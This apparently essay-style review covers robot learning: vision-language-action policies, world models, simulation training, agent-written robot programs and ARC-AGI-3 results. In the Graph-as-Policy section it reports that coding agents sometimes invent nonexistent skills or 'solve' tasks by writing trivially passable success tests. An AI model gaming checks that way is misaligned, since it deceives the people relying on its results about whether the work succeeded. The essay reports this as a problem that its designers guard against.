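π0.7 is not a pure alternative to world models, because it can use one. While the robot works, a separate network generates pictures of how the scene should look at the end of the current step. The instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to hold the handle, but a picture can. Choosing commands then becomes essentially inverse dynamics, as Ai and colleagues note. They call the picture generator "lightweight", but it is based on a 14-billion-parameter network, almost three times the size of the policy it assists.

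The predicted images made little difference to short new tasks, such as scooping rice or wiping headphones, but they helped with the shirts. They were also critical when the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, because the recordings only showed food moving from the fridge to the microwave. A good VLA can therefore do quite a lot without predicted images, but some of the strongest evidence that VLAs generalise comes from one that had them.

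Few VLAs yet predict future observations. Among the 22 that Kadam and Parsa compare in detail, only π0.7 and VLA-JEPA do. But their table includes only the first version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1, and the next version added training on the features of future images. Its success rate at following language instructions in one set of humanoid tasks was 93.3%, up from 46.6% for the first version, although NVIDIA made several other changes at the same time.

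### Instructions that don't control the robot

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) found a serious weakness in how these policies use instructions. The team took scenes in which a policy had learned to pick up one object and asked it for a different one that was visible and within reach. The table shows which object the policy tried to pick up.

| Policy | Setting | Requested object | Object from training |
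|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (VLA) | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 (VLA) | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Fast-WAM (WAM) | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA (WAM) | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 (VLA) | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 (VLA) | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

All four had succeeded at least 98% of the time in the simulated scenes when given the original instructions, so a normal test would not have revealed that they mostly ignored which object the instruction named.

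Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the two VLAs had lost the name of the new object somewhere inside the network. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to identify the requested object from the network's internal numbers, and it was almost always right. That accuracy is less surprising given that the probe read the part of the network that processes the instruction, which includes the name. Still, the result shows that the name had not been lost, even though it rarely determined what the robot did.

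The likely cause is the training data. If a scene with tomato sauce always comes with the instruction to pick up the tomato sauce, a policy can succeed without using the instruction. In another test, Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence. π0.5 still completed the original task 65% of the time when each scene had its own task, but only 12% of the time in a set where several tasks shared a scene and the policy needed the instruction to distinguish them. Fine-tuning also made π0.5's internal representations of instructions group more by scene and less by object. Jiang and colleagues say that none of this establishes the causal mechanism.

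The two WAMs failed as badly as the VLAs, so training a policy to predict video does not solve the problem. More varied data may solve it. In a similar test, Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to put rubbish in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish bin, and it did far better than π0.5.

### Walking robots and physics engines

Reinforcement learning in a physics engine has been most successful with legged robots. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single graphics card. Training a policy to walk took under four minutes for flat ground and about twenty for rough ground. In 2022, Takahiro Miki and colleagues trained a policy in simulation and took the robot on a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in Switzerland. It finished in 78 minutes, two more than a hiking planner had suggested.

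A simulated robot never behaves exactly like the real one, so engineers vary the simulation. With $\xi$ for properties such as friction, mass and motor strength, and $J$ for the total reward, they look for the policy

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\bigl[J(\pi,\xi)\bigr]$$

that does best on average over many versions of the physics. If the real robot falls within the range of variation, the policy will probably work on it too. Engineers call this domain randomisation.

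The method suits legged robots because their movement depends mostly on their own bodies, whose dimensions and masses the manufacturer knows, and on ground that mostly stays still. Even then, hand-written equations are not always enough. In 2019 Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues found motors hard to simulate, so they trained a small network on measurements from a real robot to predict the force each motor would produce. Their simulator was therefore partly a learned model, though the learned part modeled motors rather than images.

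Handling objects is harder because objects differ in weight, friction and stiffness. In the previous section's example, each finger of a gripper needed to press with 3 newtons to hold an empty cup and 12 to hold a full, wet one. A policy trained to hold every cup in that range, without sensing which one it had, would press with 12 newtons every time and could crush a paper cup. According to an article on the website of Ambi Robotics, a maker of parcel-sorting robots, simulation is very good at teaching robots to control their own parts but less good at teaching them to interact with the world.

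OpenAI still tried training in simulation in 2019, with a robot hand that turned the faces of a Rubik's Cube. After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, it solved the hardest scrambles 20% of the time and easier ones 60%. Simulation has improved since then, as SimFoundry's success with the pot and stove shows, but a pot is rigid, unlike a towel. In December 2026, DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, still presented folding a single towel as a harder achievement for a robot than a backflip. Fortune (2026) calls opening a door "deceptively difficult".

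### Robot programs written by coding agents

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of Ambi Robotics, doubts that robots will soon have enough data to learn everything from examples. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) argues for conventional engineering instead. The 100,000 years in the title is roughly how long a person would need to read the text that trains a large language model. But engineering takes a lot of human work, much of which Goldberg's group now gives to AI.

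Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *GaP*, describe the group's system, Graph-as-Policy. It is meant for jobs such as packing groceries, where the robot and its workplace stay the same but the objects and their positions vary. The robot's program is a graph, in which each node does one thing, such as finding an object in an image, planning a grasp or moving the arm, and passes its result to the next. Building one goes like this:

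1. One agent divides the job into stages, for example turning on a stove and picking up a pan of popcorn.
2. Other agents build the part of the graph for each stage from a library of 51 skills.
3. The program runs many times in a physics engine, with objects in different positions.
4. Agents find the nodes that cause failures, change them and run the program again, until success and speed stop improving.
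5. The finished program runs on the robot without the agents.

Coding agents need supervision. Chen and colleagues report that they sometimes invent skills that don't exist, or "solve" a task by writing a success test that is trivial to pass. So in Graph-as-Policy, the agents that write the program don't run the tests.

Chen and colleagues tested Graph-as-Policy on eight new benchmark tasks, four simulated and four real, including plugging in USB-C cables and washing crates. They report significantly higher success rates than those of two VLAs, π0.5 and MolmoAct2. *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) adds that on one benchmark the agents' graph came close to one built by robotics experts. But the comparison with VLAs is uneven, because Graph-as-Policy receives 3D models of every object and the range of positions they may start in, which a factory can supply but a household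 can't.

The system also uses learned perception, since its library includes networks that recognise objects and propose grasps. But it has no network trained to predict how the scene will change, because the physics engine calculates that.

### The bar that fell over

Graph-as-Policy's simulation starts from those 3D models, but the group has since had an agent build a simulation from a video. *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* (张, 2026), a report in 科技日报, describes the experiment. The researchers gave OpenAI's Astra model access to a physics engine and a video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar with a sponge. In under an hour, Astra built a simulation that reproduced the scene, including how the sponge deformed. Agents used the simulation to write and improve a control program, and the real robot then wiped the bar clean.

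In one trial, though, the robot pushed the bar over. Lorica explains that the agents could not reliably infer the bar's mass from the video. Basic mechanics shows why. If a bar of mass $m$ and width $w$ stands upright, and something pushes it sideways at height $y$, it tips when the force exceeds

$$F = \frac{m g w}{2 y}$$

For a bar 4 centimetres wide, pushed 20 centimetres above the table, the limit is about 1 newton if the bar weighs 1 kilogram and 3 newtons if it weighs 3 kilograms. A video of a gentle wipe looks the same in both cases. It shows only that the force stayed below the limit, so the bar could have any mass above some minimum.

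The failed trial was more informative, because a bar that falls must be lighter than some maximum. The researchers gave the agents the video of the failure, and the agents revised the simulation and the program and tested again. A network trained to predict video would have had the same trouble with the first video. At best it could have learned how much similar-looking bars usually weigh, and a language model may have learned that too.

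### One fix out of three

Lorica reports that coding agents at Ambi Robotics analysed 500 events from the company's parcel-sorting robots and produced three possible improvements in about ten hours. Ambi ran all three on robots in customers' warehouses for ten days. Two made the robots slower. The third raised throughput by 4.2 packages an hour, and Ambi installed it on 30% of its US fleet. 张 gives the gain as more than 15,000 packages per robot per year, which matches the hourly figure if a robot works about ten hours a day. Neither account includes the robots' original speed, so we can't tell whether this is a large improvement.

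Ambi might well have ended up worse off if it had trusted the agents and installed all three changes. O'Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, objects to the whole approach on the grounds that agents can write simulations much faster than people can record demonstrations, but somebody still has to test the results on real hardware. A policy trained in such a simulation may also exploit its errors, just as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller exploited the fireballs that faded away. Ambi could tolerate two bad ideas because a slower parcel robot does little harm, but the same rate of bad ideas would be much harder to accept in a robot that works around people.

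Lorica concludes that limited industrial jobs don't always need learned world models, and that companies developing these models should show what they add to a language model and a physics engine. That seems right for handling parcels. Lorica also suggests that learned models could fill in physical behaviour that is hard to infer from a short video, which would matter more for handling towels and food than for parcels.

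### Games without instructions

A robot in a new kitchen has to find out how things work there. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) tests a version of this ability with simple video games, each played on a grid of up to 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to experiment to discover what its few controls do and what counts as winning. It scores higher if it uses few actions compared with people.

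At the launch, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Both are general-purpose models, and neither needed a Dreamer-style world model trained for each game.

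This is strong evidence that an agent can learn the rules of a new environment quickly without a separate video model, but weak evidence about robots, because the games remove most of what makes perception difficult. With 16 possible colours, a full grid contains only 2,048 bytes, about a hundredth of the colour data in the small images that V-JEPA 2-AC uses. Every cell has an exact colour, with no glare or blur, and the game waits while the agent thinks. The agent can also learn exact rules that are short enough to write down, such as what happens when a red block meets a blue one, whereas there is no comparable rule for when a wet cup will slip.

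The earlier GPT-6 Astra beat every vision-language-action model in Guo and colleagues' RoboDojo comparison, but it failed at more than three-quarters of the simulated tasks.

### Implicit models and models written in code

Advocates of world models can reply that these agents have world models too, either hidden in their networks or written out as programs.

The best-known evidence for hidden models comes from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers. When they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. Jiang and colleagues found that information can be present in a network without controlling what it does, so changing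 the information is an important way to test whether it has any effect.

Other agents write their models as code. WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis introduced in 2024, explores a simple grid world and writes a Python program that predicts what each action does. It uses the program to plan and corrects it when a prediction fails. In their tests, it needed much less experience than deep reinforcement learning, and it could reuse its knowledge in a new environment by editing the code. The simulation of the metal bar is similar. People wrote the physics engine, but the agent chose the scene's properties to match a video and changed them after a failure, so the simulation is at least partly a learned world model.

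The reply is good, but it defends only the claim that an agent needs a world model. Many advocates make the stronger claim that the agent needs one trained to predict perception.

An agent would refute the weaker claim if it reliably achieved many different multi-step goals but nobody could extract accurate predictions from its network, its memory or any program it uses. Under its assumptions, the theorem by Richens and colleagues rules out such an agent, and none of the systems in this section comes close to being one.

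The stronger claim is easier to test. Researchers could train two policies with the same network size, recordings and amount of compute, but train only one to predict future images or their latent representations. If the other did just as well on new tasks with real robots, predicting perception would be unnecessary for those tasks, regardless of any model the policy had formed during training. Existing comparisons don't meet these conditions. π0.7 was tested without sub-goal images but had been trained with them, Fast-WAM had been trained to predict video, and the Gemma-based Minecraft agent was trained on less gameplay than Dreamer 4.

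Coding agents need a different test, on tasks that are hard to simulate in code. One group could give an agent a physics engine and 50 real attempts at folding unfamiliar towels, and another could use the same 50 attempts to adapt a model pretrained on video. If the agent's simulation led to equally good folding, the case for learning from video would be much weaker. Success with parcels and metal bars but not with towels would show where a model trained on perception is worth having.
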